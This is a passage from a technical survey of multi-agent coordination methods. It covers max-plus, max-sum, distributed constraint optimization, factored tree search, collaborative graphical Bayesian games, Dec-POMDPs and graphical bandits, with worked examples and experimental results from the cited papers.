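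Kok and Vlassis tested the methods on 480 random graphs, each with 12 agents. Each agent had four actions, which gave about 17 million joint actions per graph. On each edge, one pair of actions earned between 5 and 15. If only one of the two agents chose its part of that pair, the edge earned nothing, and any other combination earned between 0 and 10. The agents faced the same decision in every round and knew the graph but not the payoffs. The table gives the payoff after 15,000 rounds of learning as a percentage of the optimum.

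| Method | 1 to 2 neighbours | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-based split, elimination | 100.0 | 99.8 | too slow | too slow |
| Edge-based split, agent update, elimination | 99.2 | 98.4 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| Edge-based split, agent update, anytime max-plus | 99.1 | 98.2 | 97.2 | 96.5 |
| Edge-based split, edge update, anytime max-plus | 98.6 | 96.3 | 94.2 | 92.6 |
| Random choice, keeping the best found | 92.7 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
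| Independent learners | 87.0 | 85.7 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| Coordinated Reinforcement Learning | 41.1 | 44.2 | too slow | too slow |

Replacing elimination with max-plus lowered the result by at most about one percentage point. The advantage over simpler methods is smaller than it looks on this scale, since random trial already reaches 91%, and the edge update is only slightly better than random trial on the densest graphs.

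The low scores in the last row come from a method that gives every agent's table the full team-wide error. Kok and Vlassis saw its estimates grow without limit until the agents acted as if at random. With 12 tables and their step size of 0.2, each update changes the estimated total by 2.4 times the error, so it overshoots and the next error is larger. A smaller step size might have narrowed the gap.

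They also tested a sequential problem in which eight sensors track two moving targets. Three sensors must focus on a target at once to hit it, and three hits capture it. Each capture pays 30 in total, and each use of a sensor costs 1. A hand-written optimal policy with the same random exploration as the learners averaged 38.5 per episode. The edge update with max-plus averaged 27.7, the agent update 23.7, a learner that treated the joint action as a single choice 19.1, and independent learners 6.0. All the learners fell well short of the optimum, partly because pairwise tables cannot fully represent a capture that needs three sensors. The agent-based split can represent such a capture, and it caught the targets in fewer steps (6.4 against 8.8), but it was slow to learn which sensors could stay idle and earned only 24.8.

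### Distributed constraint optimization

Meanwhile, researchers on sensor networks and scheduling had been working on nearly the same problem under another name. In a *distributed constraint optimization problem*, each agent controls one or more variables, each function depends on a few variables, and the agents look for values that maximize the sum of the functions (or minimize it, if the functions are costs). If every agent controls one variable, this is the same as finding the best joint action in a coordination graph once the context is known. Here, though, the functions are usually given, and each agent knows only the functions it takes part in and talks only to its neighbours, so researchers count messages and memory as well as computing time.

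Exact methods for these problems face the same obstacle as variable elimination. One of them, DPOP, arranges the agents in a tree and passes tables up it, and the largest table grows exponentially with the tree's width. In *Decentralised Coordination of Low-Power Embedded Devices Using the Max-Sum Algorithm*, Farinelli, Rogers and colleagues (2008) wanted to coordinate sensors with 8 kilobytes of memory. On benchmark problems with three actions per agent, DPOP's largest table held 2,187 numbers for 10 agents, already too many for these sensors, and 1,594,323 for 25 agents.

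Simple approximate methods need very little memory. In the distributed stochastic algorithm, each agent sees its neighbours' current actions and, with a fixed probability, switches to its best reply. But agents that exchange only their current actions can get stuck, as the junctions do at MMM when quiet hours begin.

Farinelli and colleagues instead used *max-sum*, which is max-plus on a factor graph. Agents and local payoffs both send messages. An agent passes each payoff the sum of what it has received from its other payoffs, and a payoff passes each agent

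$$r_{e\to i}(a_i) = \max_{a_{e}\setminus a_i}\Big[u_e(a_e) + \sum_{k\in e,\,k\neq i} q_{k\to e}(a_k)\Big],$$

where $q_{k\to e}$ is the message from agent $k$ to payoff $e$, and the maximum is over the actions of everyone in the scope except $i$. If all payoffs are pairwise, combining the two steps gives the max-plus formula, and *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* (2021) treats the two as implementations of one algorithm. Max-sum also handles larger scopes without artificial agents, though the work per message grows exponentially with the scope.

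How the payoff is divided affects whether the factor graph has loops. Farinelli and colleagues gave each agent one function that depends on its own action and its neighbours' actions. For three agents in a row, agent 1's function involves agents 1 and 2, agent 2's involves all three, and agent 3's involves 2 and 3. This factor graph has loops, but the same row has none if the payoff is divided into pairwise tables.

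They tested max-sum on graph colouring, in which neighbouring agents should choose different colours. On graphs known to be colourable, its total conflicts over a run were as low as a fifth of those of the simpler methods. On harder benchmark graphs with 10 to 25 agents, it failed to settle within 50 rounds in 55% to 93% of runs. They then changed each agent's function to also count conflicts among the agent's neighbours, which gives extra weight to conflicts inside triangles. With this change, every run settled, in 10 to 13 rounds on average. With 25 agents, max-sum ended 0.44 conflicts above the optimum, compared with 0.98 for the distributed stochastic algorithm. The standard errors were 0.30 and 0.16, so the gap is suggestive at best, and with 10 agents both methods were practically optimal. Max-sum sent at least ten times as much data as the simpler methods, but it still worked well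 when 90% of messages were lost, because agents keep sending the same information.

### Cutting loops and bounding the loss

Max-sum messages may not settle when the factor graph has loops. Rogers, Farinelli and colleagues (2010), in *Bounded Approximate Decentralised Coordination via the Max-Sum Algorithm*, cut links in the graph until it is a tree, solve the tree exactly and calculate the most payoff the cuts could have lost.

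The weight of a link between an agent and a local payoff is the most that the agent's action can change that payoff, over all possible actions of the other agents. The method cuts links until a tree remains, choosing those with the smallest total weight. It replaces each payoff that lost a link with its lowest value over the actions of the agents cut from it. The true optimum is at most the best total on the tree plus $B$, a bound on the effect of the cuts. For pairwise payoffs, $B$ is the sum of the weights of the cut links.

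In the rush-hour triangle, the payoff of 1 for matching lights at junctions 1 and 3 has links of weight 1, while all the other links have weights of 3 or 4. Cutting the link to junction 3 replaces this payoff with its worst case, which is 0 whatever junction 1 does. The best joint action on the resulting tree is MMM, which earns 8, so no joint action can earn more than 8 + 1 = 9 in the full problem. MMM earns 9 once the missing payoff is restored, so it is optimal.

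Usually the limit is looser. In an example from Rogers and colleagues, the method finds a joint action worth 11 and an upper limit of 13 on the optimum, which is 12. In their tests on random graphs with two or three neighbours per agent, the limit was typically 1.23 times the payoff found, which guaranteed at least 81% of the optimum. Wherever they could compute the optimum, the actual payoff was at least 95% of it.

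The guarantee can come with a lower payoff. On a benchmark problem with 16 agents, the bounded method earned 247.5, ordinary max-sum with loops averaged 261.4, and the optimum was 264.7. Ordinary max-sum earned more on most of the ten problems in this comparison, but the bounded method earned more with 10 agents and slightly more with 40.

Other researchers kept the loops and changed how the messages travel. The survey *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (2016) describes an improved version of the bound and a variant of max-sum that is guaranteed to converge. In that variant, messages flow in one direction along an ordering of the agents during one phase and in the opposite direction during a later phase, so none can return to its sender within a phase. *Improving Max-Sum through Decimation to Solve Loopy Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2017) uses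 *decimation*, which fixes some variables' values and continues with the rest.

### Planning ahead with a factored search tree

All these methods choose a joint action from given tables. A team that must plan several steps ahead often has only a simulator, which returns a next state and a reward for any joint action. *Monte Carlo tree search* plans with such a simulator by running many imagined futures from the current situation. At each point in the tree, it records the average return $\bar Q$ of every action and the number of times $n$ it has tried that action. It then tries the action with the highest value of

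$$\bar Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\log(N+1)}{n}},$$

where $N$ is the number of visits to that point and $c$ controls how strongly the search favours actions it has seldom tried. With many agents, most joint actions never get a single trial.

*Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (Amato and Oliehoek, 2014) describes a search that keeps statistics for small groups of agents. For each combination of a group's actions, it stores the whole team's average return and the number of trials, and computes a score from them. It then uses variable elimination to find the joint action with the largest sum of scores over the groups.

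Because every group records the team's whole return, the sum counts some payoffs more than once. Suppose the search tries all eight joint actions of the junctions equally often and only the immediate payoff matters. In rush hour, the average return is 6.5 when junctions 1 and 2 show MM and 6 when junctions 2 and 3 do, so MMM scores 12.5 instead of 8. Every other joint action's score is also 4.5 too high, so the ranking is correct. In quiet hours, scores are 3 too high when junction 2 shows M and 5 too high when it shows S. This doesn't change the choice, because SSS is the best joint action, but a similar bias could change it in another problem. Amato and Oliehoek proved that the method finds the best joint action in the limit if the groups share no agents and the search samples their actions independently. If groups overlap, the loss stays small as long as the shared agents' actions have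 little effect on each local payoff.

The agents in this model share all their observations but may not see the full state, so each node in the tree stands for a history of joint actions and observations. A second variant gives each group its own tree, which records only that group's actions and observations. It needs far fewer simulations but can fail to converge.

In a firefighting problem with four agents and 81 joint actions, both factored variants did well after few simulations, but ordinary search overtook them given enough simulations. With ten agents and 59,049 joint actions, ordinary search did only slightly better than random choice, and both variants did much better. On a sensor problem, the variant with separate trees levelled off at a poor solution because a group's history no longer contained the target's previous position.

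Choudhury and colleagues replaced elimination with max-plus in this search. They keep records only for single agents and pairs, so the memory per state grows with the number of edges rather than the size of the largest group. The graph can also change from state to state. A bonus for untried actions builds up as messages circulate around loops if it is included in every message, so the search adds a pair's bonus only once, after the last round. In their tests, a bonus on each agent's own action was enough, and the pair bonus made little difference.

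On the computer network problem with 32 machines in a ring, the max-plus search took about 16 seconds and the elimination version about 35, with similar returns. A ring is easy for elimination because its induced width is 2. The gap was wider in a new problem where drones, each with ten actions, fly to shared landing areas and must avoid one another. Drones share an edge if they are close together or have the same destination. With eight drones, max-plus took about 1 second, compared with 40 for the elimination version. It also earned slightly more, partly because the elimination version had to use a fixed graph. Elimination and ordinary tree search ran out of memory on larger teams, while max-plus handled 48 drones with an average of 11.8 neighbours each. No exact solution was available for comparison on graphs that dense, and the designers still had to supply the rule for drawing the edges.

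## Teams with private observations: collaborative graphical Bayesian games (2008 to 2013)

Variable elimination and max-plus find a joint action for a context that all the agents see or can tell one another about. Agents that cannot share what they see must each act on their own private information, or type, so the team has to agree on a joint policy beforehand. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that finding the best joint policy is NP-hard even for two agents. The problem gets harder as the team grows, but local payoffs can reduce this added difficulty. *Exploiting Locality of Interaction in Factored Dec-POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2008) combines types and local payoffs in one model, the *collaborative graphical Bayesian game*.

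In a Bayesian game, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967, players hold private information. The game is collaborative if all players receive the same payoff, and "graphical" here means that this payoff is a sum of local payoffs.

### The model

As in team theory, each agent $i$ has a type $\theta_i$ and a decision rule $\delta_i$. A local payoff $u_e(\theta_e, a_e)$ now depends on types as well as actions, and $\Pr(\theta_e)$ is the probability that the agents in its scope have the types $\theta_e$. The team looks for the joint policy $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n)$ with the largest value

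$$V(\delta) = \sum_e \sum_{\theta_e} \Pr(\theta_e)\, u_e\big(\theta_e, \delta_e(\theta_e)\big),$$

where $\delta_e(\theta_e)$ lists the actions that the rules prescribe for those types.

Only the local type probabilities enter this formula, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If 100 agents stand in a row and each has two types, there are $2^{100}$ combinations of types, but the formula uses only 396 probabilities, four for each of the 99 neighbouring pairs. Oliehoek and colleagues assume that the designer can obtain these probabilities. In general that requires a compact description of the full distribution, because summing $2^{100}$ probabilities is infeasible.

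Often the payoff depends on a hidden state $s$, and the types $\theta$ give only partial information about it. The payoff for given types and actions is then an average over the states, $u(\theta,a) = \sum_s \Pr(s \mid \theta)\,u(s,a)$.

### Two firefighters and three houses

A small example from Oliehoek and colleagues has three houses in a row. House 2 is on fire, and both agents know it. Agent 1 can go to house 1 or house 2, and agent 2 can go to house 2 or house 3. Of the other two houses, only house 1 is burning with probability 0.10, only house 3 with probability 0.15, both with probability 0.05 and neither with probability 0.70. Agent 1 looks at house 1 from a distance and agent 2 looks at house 3. Each agent has two types, seeing flames or seeing none, and what it sees is correct with probability 0.9. The team earns 2 for a burning house with one agent at it, 3 if both agents go to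 house 2, and nothing for a house that isn't burning.

The table gives, for each pair of observations, its probability and the payoff of each joint action multiplied by that probability.

| Who sees flames | Probability | Houses 1 and 2 | Houses 1 and 3 | Both at house 2 | Houses 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 0.07 | 0.239 | 0.207 | 0.210 | 0.248 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.15 | 0.471 | 0.183 | 0.450 | 0.312 |
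| Only agent 2 | 0.19 | 0.391 | 0.263 | 0.570 | 0.632 |
| Neither | 0.59 | 1.199 | 0.047 | 1.770 | 1.208 |

The first entry, for instance, is a sum over the four possible states. The probability that both agents see flames and houses 1 and 3 are both safe is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007. The corresponding probabilities are 0.009 for only house 1 burning, 0.0135 for only house 3 and 0.0405 for both. Sending the agents to houses 1 and 2 earns 2, 4, 2 and 4 in these states, so the entry is 0.014 + 0.036 + 0.027 + 0.162 = 0.239.

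The value of a policy is the sum of one entry from each row. Each agent has four rules, so there are 16 joint policies. Twelve of them send at least one agent away from house 2 even when neither agent sees flames, and none of those has a value above 2.56. The next table lists the other four, along with the best value the agents could achieve if they shared their observations.

| Policy | Expected payoff |
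|---|---|
| Both always go to house 2 | 3.00 |
| Agent 1 goes to house 1 if it sees flames there; agent 2 stays at house 2 | 3.05 |
| Each goes to its neighbouring house if it sees flames there | 3.08 |
| Agent 2 goes to house 3 if it sees flames there; agent 1 stays at house 2 | **3.10** |
| Best joint action when the agents share both observations | 3.12 |

Let $p$ be the probability an agent assigns to its neighbouring house being on fire. If its partner is at house 2, leaving house 2 changes the expected payoff from 3 to $2 + 2p$, which is better if $p$ is above one half. After seeing flames, agent 1 puts $p$ at 0.61 and agent 2 at 0.69, so either would be right to leave if the other always stayed. But if the partner has already left, leaving replaces a certain payoff of 2 at house 2 with an expected $2p$ at the neighbouring house, which is never more.

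Two reactions are therefore worse than one. If agent 2 reacts to flames, agent 1's own reaction raises the team's payoff by 0.021 when agent 2 has seen nothing and lowers it by 0.041 when agent 2 has seen flames too. Agent 1 can't tell these cases apart, so it does better to ignore its observation. Agent 2 should be the one to react because house 3 is more likely to be burning. If the agents could share their observations, agent 1 would go to house 1 only when agent 2 had seen no flames, and the team would gain the 0.021.

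*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) measures a similar gap for language models working in pairs. It follows Marschak in treating the pair as a two-member team with private information. The "tax" is the score of the better model when it sees everything, minus the score of the pair when each model sees only its part. The tax cannot be negative if the model that sees everything uses the best possible policy. For the two firefighters, who exchange no messages, the equivalent figure is 0.02.

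In this example the best policy is also the only one that neither agent can improve alone. Alternating maximization, a search in which each agent in turn switches to its best reply, therefore finds it from any starting point. Usually there are several such policies, as in the junction example, and the search can stop at a poor one. Some starting points guarantee a minimum quality, but Oliehoek and colleagues note that this guarantee weakens exponentially as the team grows.

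### Two kinds of independence

The missing edges of a coordination graph express *agent independence*, Oliehoek and colleagues' term for the fact that each local payoff depends on only a few agents. They pointed out that every Bayesian game also has *type independence*. An agent has only one type at a time, so the action it would take after seeing flames has no effect on what the team earns when it sees none. In the firefighting example, the team must make four choices, one for each type of each agent, but each row of the table depends on only two of them.

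Earlier work had used only one kind of structure at a time. In 2008, Oliehoek and colleagues treated each agent's entire rule as a single action and ran an ordinary search on the coordination graph. This keeps the tables local, but each table needs an entry for every combination of its agents' rules, and an agent with four types and four actions has $4^4 = 256$ rules. Another approach makes a separate table for each combination of all the agents' types, but it ignores the coordination graph.

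To use both, Oliehoek and colleagues split the value into *contributions*, one for each local payoff and each combination of types in its scope:

$$C^e_{\theta_e}(a_e) = \Pr(\theta_e)\,u_e(\theta_e,a_e).$$

They then drew a factor graph with a circle for each type of each agent and a square for each contribution. A line joins each type to every contribution in which the agent has that type. The variable in each circle is the action the agent will take if it has that type. Choosing an action for every circle therefore gives a joint policy, and its value is the sum of the contributions. For ten agents in a row, with four types and four actions each, the sizes compare as follows.

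| Independence used | Number of tables | Entries in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents only | 9 | 65,536 | 589,824 |
| Types only | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Both | 144 | 16 | 2,304 |

For the two firefighters, the graph is a ring of four circles and four squares. Agent 1's choice after seeing flames shares one contribution with each of agent 2's two choices, and so does its choice after seeing no flames.

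### Why elimination gains little

Since the value is now a sum of small tables, variable elimination applies directly and finds the best joint policy, but the induced width grows with the number of types. Consider a local payoff with $k$ agents in its scope, and the first time that elimination removes a type of one of them, say agent $i$. That type appears in one contribution for every combination of the other agents' types, and none of those types has been eliminated yet. The new table must therefore cover every type of the other $k-1$ agents. If each agent has at least $m$ types, the width is at least $(k-1)m$, and the table has at least $|A|^{(k-1)m}$ entries when every agent has $|A|$ actions.

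With two agents, 100 types each and two actions, the first removal produces a table of $2^{100}$ entries, one for every rule of the other agent, and no order of removal avoids this. The 2011 article states the bound in terms of the largest list of types. *Exploiting Structure in Cooperative Bayesian Games* (Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan, 2012) uses the smallest list, and an example with unequal numbers of types shows that this is correct. If agent 1 has two types and agent 2 has 100, elimination can remove agent 2's types first. Each of them has only agent 1's two types as neighbours, so no table has more than four entries.

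Splitting agents into types can even add work. Suppose each of the three junctions had its own sensor with two possible readings and could not share its reading with the others. Each junction would then have four rules. Removing whole junctions from one end creates tables of four entries, one for each rule of the next junction. Removing types one at a time from the same end creates a table over three choices, which has eight entries. Oliehoek and colleagues give a three-agent example with this pattern.

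### One round of messages

Max-plus fares better because it never merges tables. Let $\rho$ be the number of local payoffs, $\rho_*$ the largest number that any agent takes part in, and $|\Theta|$ the largest number of types. There are at most $\rho|\Theta|^k$ contributions. Each sends $k$ messages per round, and working out a message means going through at most $|A|^k$ combinations of actions. Each type, in turn, adds up messages from at most $\rho_*|\Theta|^{k-1}$ contributions. Oliehoek and colleagues combine these counts into a bound on the cost of one round,

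$$O\big(|A|^k\, k^2\, \rho\,\rho_*\, |\Theta|^{2k-1}\big).$$

The only exponent is $k$, the number of agents in the largest scope. When scopes are pairs, the computation grows at most with the cube of the number of types. For the two agents with 100 types each, there are 10,000 contributions with four entries each, and computing their messages takes 80,000 sums per round.

On the firefighters' ring, max-plus finds the best policy. Each message can be written as the gain from leaving house 2 instead of staying there. Once the messages settle, agent 1's choice after seeing flames receives +0.021 from the contribution in which agent 2 sees none and −0.041 from the one in which both see flames. The sum is −0.020, so agent 1 stays. Agent 2's choice after seeing flames receives +0.062 and −0.012, a sum of +0.050, so agent 2 goes to house 3. In size, these sums equal the amounts by which 3.10 exceeds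 3.08 and 3.05. The loop causes no error here because the contribution in which neither agent sees flames favours staying so strongly that the messages it sends don't depend on the messages it receives, so nothing travels all the way round the ring and gets counted twice.

On other graphs with loops, the messages may never converge, and if they do, the resulting policy may not be optimal. The bound on computation applies to each round, not to the number of rounds. Fixing the number of rounds at some $k$ in advance makes the method fast, but then there is no bound on the loss. Oliehoek and colleagues think this is hard to avoid, because complexity results suggest that no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of types can guarantee a solution within any chosen error. They suggest that cutting links, as Rogers and colleagues did, might still give a fixed bound on the error.

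### Random games

To compare the methods, Oliehoek and colleagues generated 1,000 random games for each setting. They added local payoffs until the graph connected all the agents, and drew the payoffs from a normal distribution. They gave each method 5 seconds and 1 gigabyte of memory per game, and plotted its result only if it finished all 1,000 games. Max-plus ran 25 rounds from each of 10 starts.

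With pairwise payoffs, three types and three actions, a branch-and-bound search that guarantees the best policy handled at most four agents. It builds a policy piece by piece and drops any partial policy that cannot beat the best one found so far. Elimination on the new graph handled slightly more. With six agents its average time would probably have been under 5 seconds, but at least one game took longer. Max-plus found the best policy in every case that an exact method could check. Alternating maximization and cross-entropy search, which samples policies and concentrates on the better ones, earned less as the number of agents grew and took longer except on the smallest games.

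In the experiments, as predicted, elimination was no faster on the new graph than on the one that uses agent independence alone, and it was sometimes slightly slower. With three agents in each local payoff, max-plus typically missed the true optimum, but its average payoff did not differ significantly from elimination's.

For larger teams, Oliehoek and colleagues allowed 30 seconds per game and gave each agent four types and four actions. Max-plus reached 50 agents on the agents-only graph and 725 on the graph that uses both kinds of independence, where memory rather than time set the limit. Nobody could compute the optimum for games of that size, so the evidence for solution quality is indirect. The total payoff grew in step with the number of local payoffs, and the two versions of max-plus earned about the same up to 50 agents. These results rule out a collapse in quality, but not a constant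 shortfall of a few per cent.

They also scattered firefighters and houses at random over a square, with each agent choosing among the nearest houses. Max-plus was again the fastest method as the numbers of agents and actions grew, but all the methods found policies of equal value, so the test compares only their speed. The running time of max-plus grew exponentially with the number of houses each agent could observe, because an agent that watches five houses has $2^5 = 32$ types and each further house doubles the number.

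### Games in sequence

Firefighters usually act more than once, which can be modeled as a *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. This is a Markov decision process, here with a fixed number of stages, in which each agent makes a private observation at every stage and no agent sees the state. Finding the best policy is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it, even if P = NP. The same is true of finding a policy whose value is within a given distance of the best. A method that always runs in polynomial time therefore cannot guarantee that its error stays within a given bound.

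Each stage of such a problem is a Bayesian game. An agent's type is its history of actions and observations so far, and the payoff of a joint action is the expected total reward from that stage to the end. The probability of each combination of histories depends on the rules the team used at earlier stages, so the team must choose those rules first. It can solve the game for stage 0, use the solution to compute the type probabilities for stage 1, solve that game, and continue to the last stage.

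If the reward is a sum of local rewards, each of these games has local payoffs. Oliehoek and colleagues proved in 2008 that solving the games in order gives an optimal policy if the payoffs are the expected rewards under an optimal policy. Computing those payoffs seems to require an optimal policy, except at the last stage, where only the immediate reward remains. The last stage also takes the most computation because its histories are the longest.

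Their test problem has three firefighters and four houses in a row. Each agent chooses between its two nearest houses, unattended fires grow and spread, and the team loses points for every burning house. With four stages, each agent has eight possible observation histories at the last stage, which gives it $2^8 = 256$ rules and the team 16.8 million joint rules. Removing agents 1 and 3 separately means checking only about 131,000 pairs of rules. Using elimination only at the last stage cut the search for the optimal policy from 4,834 seconds to 12.67. With three stages, setting up the graph took more time than it saved, and the search took 0.46 seconds instead of 0.15.

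The earlier stages offer less to work with, because the effects of an action spread. In the last stage of this problem, every local payoff involves at most two agents. One stage earlier, two of the four already involve all three. Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan (2013), in *Approximate Solutions for Factored Dec-POMDPs with Many Agents*, therefore gave up exactness and made four approximations:

- They fixed the scopes in advance, using those of the immediate reward at every stage. An agent several houses away still has some influence, but they expected it to be small.
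- They took the payoffs from a smaller problem that they could solve, such as one with two firefighters, and reused its values for every neighbouring pair. They call this *transfer planning*.
- They calculated the type probabilities as if the fire levels and the agents' histories were largely independent of one another.
- They solved each game with max-plus on the graph of types and contributions.

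On firefighting problems small enough to solve exactly, with two agents over up to six stages or three agents over four, the method matched the optimal value when its values came from a two-agent problem in which the agents share all past observations and keep only the latest one private. The results were close to optimal with values that take less computation and assume that one controller sees the whole state.

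In a second test problem, islands send radio messages, and neighbours that transmit at the same time block each other. A policy in which each island always takes one fixed action was optimal for three islands and nearly optimal for four. Oliehoek and colleagues explain why such a crude policy does well by a trade-off that the two firefighters also face. An agent that acts on its private observations gets a higher local payoff but becomes harder for its partners to predict.

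In the firefighting problem, the method produced policies for 1,000 agents over two or three stages, 750 agents over four, 300 over five and 100 over six. Earlier methods for general Dec-POMDPs had reached at most 20 agents. Running time grew linearly with the number of agents, and memory was again the limit. At these sizes, the only comparison was with a random policy. Oliehoek and colleagues argue that the results are close to optimal because the expected loss was about the same over six stages as over five, so almost no fires can have been burning at the end. This is indirect evidence, and it supports the results for longer problems with many agents.

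The method scales poorly with the number of stages, because the number of types multiplies with every observation. On the radio problem, with its three possible observations, each island has 27 histories at the fourth stage. One payoff shared by three islands then has $27^3 = 19{,}683$ contributions, and the method ran out of memory on longer problems. Grouping histories that call for similar actions would reduce this number, but Oliehoek and colleagues left that to future work.

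*Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (2024) gives results for small benchmark problems with up to 2,000 stages, hundreds of times as many as the 2013 method could handle. Because these problems are small, it doesn't replace the 2013 method for large teams.

Other recent work changes what the agents know. In *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (2024), the agents share information in a hierarchy. The solver passes once down the hierarchy to compute values and once back up to choose actions. It solves a single stage in time linear in the number of agents, actions and game-tree nodes, while the usual method takes doubly exponential time. Ho and Chu's partially nested teams had become tractable for a related reason. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024) avoids the decentralized problem by starting from policies for a team that shares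 all its observations, which are easier to compute, and letting the agents exchange suggested actions.

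## Learning from one total reward under changing contexts (2011)

In the firefighter and football examples, a designer wrote down the payoffs or worked them out from a model beforehand. A team that doesn't know its payoffs in advance has to learn them by acting, and it loses payoff with each poor choice along the way. The standard model of this trade-off is the *bandit problem*, named after the slot machine. In each round, a learner chooses one action and receives a random payoff for it, without finding out what the other actions would have given. If it always repeats the action that has done best so far, it may miss a better one, but if it keeps trying the others, it gives up payoff.

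In a *contextual* bandit problem, the learner sees a context before each choice. *Regret* is the total shortfall from always choosing the best joint action for the context at hand. Over $T$ rounds it is

$$R(T) = E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_a u(x_t,a) - u(x_t,a_t)\Big)\Big],$$

where $u$ is now the average payoff. Choosing SSS in rush hour adds 2 to the regret of the three junctions, although SSS is the best choice in quiet hours. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

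Joint actions are harder to compare when the context changes between rounds, because the junctions may not be able to try MMM and then SSS under the same conditions. Thirty yes-or-no context variables have more than a billion combinations, so a learner may never see the same context twice. It has to use the rewards it received in one context to predict payoffs in another.

*Graphical Models for Bandit Problems* shows how to do this when the payoff is factored. The learner sees the whole context and chooses every agent's action. It knows the scope of each local payoff but not its values. After each round it observes only the team's total reward, a noisy number between 0 and 1. This is called *total-reward feedback*, and it makes the task harder than seeing each local payoff separately. The contexts may arrive in any order, including the worst one for the learner.

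Amin, Kearns and Syed put the context variables and the action variables into an *interaction graph*, with an edge between any two that share a local payoff. Their example is a search engine choosing an advertisement for someone who wants a flight. The context is the origin and destination in the query. The "agents" are the advertisement's origin, its destination, its price class and the brand of any hotel offer. Four local payoffs make up the chance of a click. One depends on the advertised origin, destination and price, and another on the hotel, destination and price. Each of the other two compares an advertised city with the corresponding city in the query. With 100 cities, five price classes and ten hotel brands, there are five billion combinations of query and advertisement, but the four tables have only 75,000 entries.

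### Ten plays for sixteen totals

The unknown payoff is linear in those table entries. Write all the entries of all the tables in one list $f$ of length $N$. For each context and joint action, let $z(x,a)$ be a list of the same length with a 1 for every entry that applies and a 0 for every other. Then

$$u(x,a) = f \cdot z(x,a).$$

The payoff tables for the junctions have 12 entries, eight for $u_{12}$ (four in each period) and four for $u_{23}$. For MMM in rush hour, $z$ has a 1 at the rush-hour MM entry of $u_{12}$ and at the MM entry of $u_{23}$, and zeros at the other ten entries.

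If one list $z$ is a weighted sum of others, its total is the same weighted sum of their totals, so a learner who knows those totals can calculate the total for $z$. The *rank* of the collection of lists, written $D$ here, is the number of totals the learner must observe before it can calculate all the rest. With two periods and eight joint actions, the junctions have 16 lists, and their rank is 10. In the table, the learner has played the ten combinations in plain type, observed their totals without noise, and calculated the six totals in bold.

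| Joint action | Rush hour | Quiet hours |
|---|---|---|
| MMM | 8 | 5 |
| MMS | 5 | **2** |
| MSM | 3 | 3 |
| MSS | 5 | **5** |
| SMM | 4 | 4 |
| SMS | **1** | **1** |
| SSM | 4 | 5 |
| SSS | **6** | **7** |

For instance, moving junction 3 from M to S while junction 2 shows S raised the rush-hour total from 3 to 5. The table $u_{23}$ is the same in both periods, so the same move must add 2 in quiet hours. SSM earned 5 in quiet hours, so the learner can infer, without ever playing SSS, that it earns 7 and is the best joint action for that period.

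The rank is 10 instead of 12 because, as in the first section, payoff can shift between $u_{12}$ and $u_{23}$ without changing any total. Each action of junction 2 allows one such shift.

The saving grows with the number of agents. A row of ten agents with two actions each and no context has nine tables and 36 entries. Each of the eight inner agents allows two such shifts, so the rank is 36 − 16 = 20, compared with 1,024 joint actions. For the row of 100 agents with four actions each, the rank is 1,192. Amin and colleagues show that with pairwise payoffs the rank is at least proportional to the number of variables. If the payoff does not split at all, the rank equals the number of context-action combinations, so the method saves nothing.

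### Searching with totals only

Variable elimination needs the local tables, which total-reward feedback does not reveal. BestAct, the first of the algorithm's two subroutines, instead uses total rewards to find a good joint action. Suppose for now that it can look up the total for any joint action in the current context.

When the action part of the graph is a tree, BestAct picks a root and works inwards from the leaves. To find an agent's best reply to its parent's action, it compares whole-team totals that differ only in that agent's action and the replies of the agents below it. The other agents stay at an arbitrary default, so their payoffs are the same in every total and cancel.

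With junction 1 as the root and M as its default, junction 3 does best in quiet hours by copying junction 2, because MMM (5) beats MMS (2) and MSS (5) beats MSM (3). If junction 1 chooses S, junction 2 does best by choosing S too, because SSS (7) beats SMM (4). The root then settles on SSS, since the best total with junction 1 on M is 5. For the row of 100 agents, the search looks up 1,588 totals, which is also the number of combinations that ordinary elimination checks.

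If each total may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, the errors add up along the tree, so the chosen joint action is at most $2n\varepsilon$ worse than the best for $n$ agents. For graphs with loops, a version of the search works on groups of agents arranged in a tree.

### Predict or play

The second subroutine, PayEst, supplies the totals. It belongs to a family of algorithms called "Knows What It Knows", which either give an accurate prediction or return "don't know". Without noise, if $z(x,a)$ is a weighted sum of lists from earlier plays, PayEst returns the same weighted sum of their payoffs. Otherwise it returns "don't know". Each time it does, the new play adds a list that is not a weighted sum of the earlier ones, so this can happen at most $D$ times.

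The full algorithm, GraphicalBandits, runs BestAct on each round's context, using PayEst to predict the totals. If PayEst predicts every total, the team plays the joint action that BestAct finds. As soon as PayEst returns "don't know", the search stops, the team plays the joint action whose total was missing, and PayEst records the payoff. Each round therefore either earns close to the highest possible payoff or adds to what the learner can predict.

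Suppose the junctions start with a run of rush hours and there is no noise. The team first plays MMM because the search requires its total. In the next five rounds it plays MMS, MSM, MSS, SMM and SSS, and from then on it plays MMM. When quiet hours come, it plays MMM, MSM, SMM and SSS once each and then stays with SSS. The ten exploratory rounds add 17 to the regret in rush hour and 9 in quiet hours, so the regret never rises above 26.

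When rewards are noisy, playing each list once is not enough, because errors in those plays carry over into the predictions based on them. Amin and colleagues use a 2009 regression method by Cesa-Bianchi and others. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all its predictions are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, and it returns "don't know" at most about $D/\varepsilon^2$ times, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore roughly quadruples the limit on these exploratory rounds, the same scaling as in averaging noisy measurements.

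### Regret and running time

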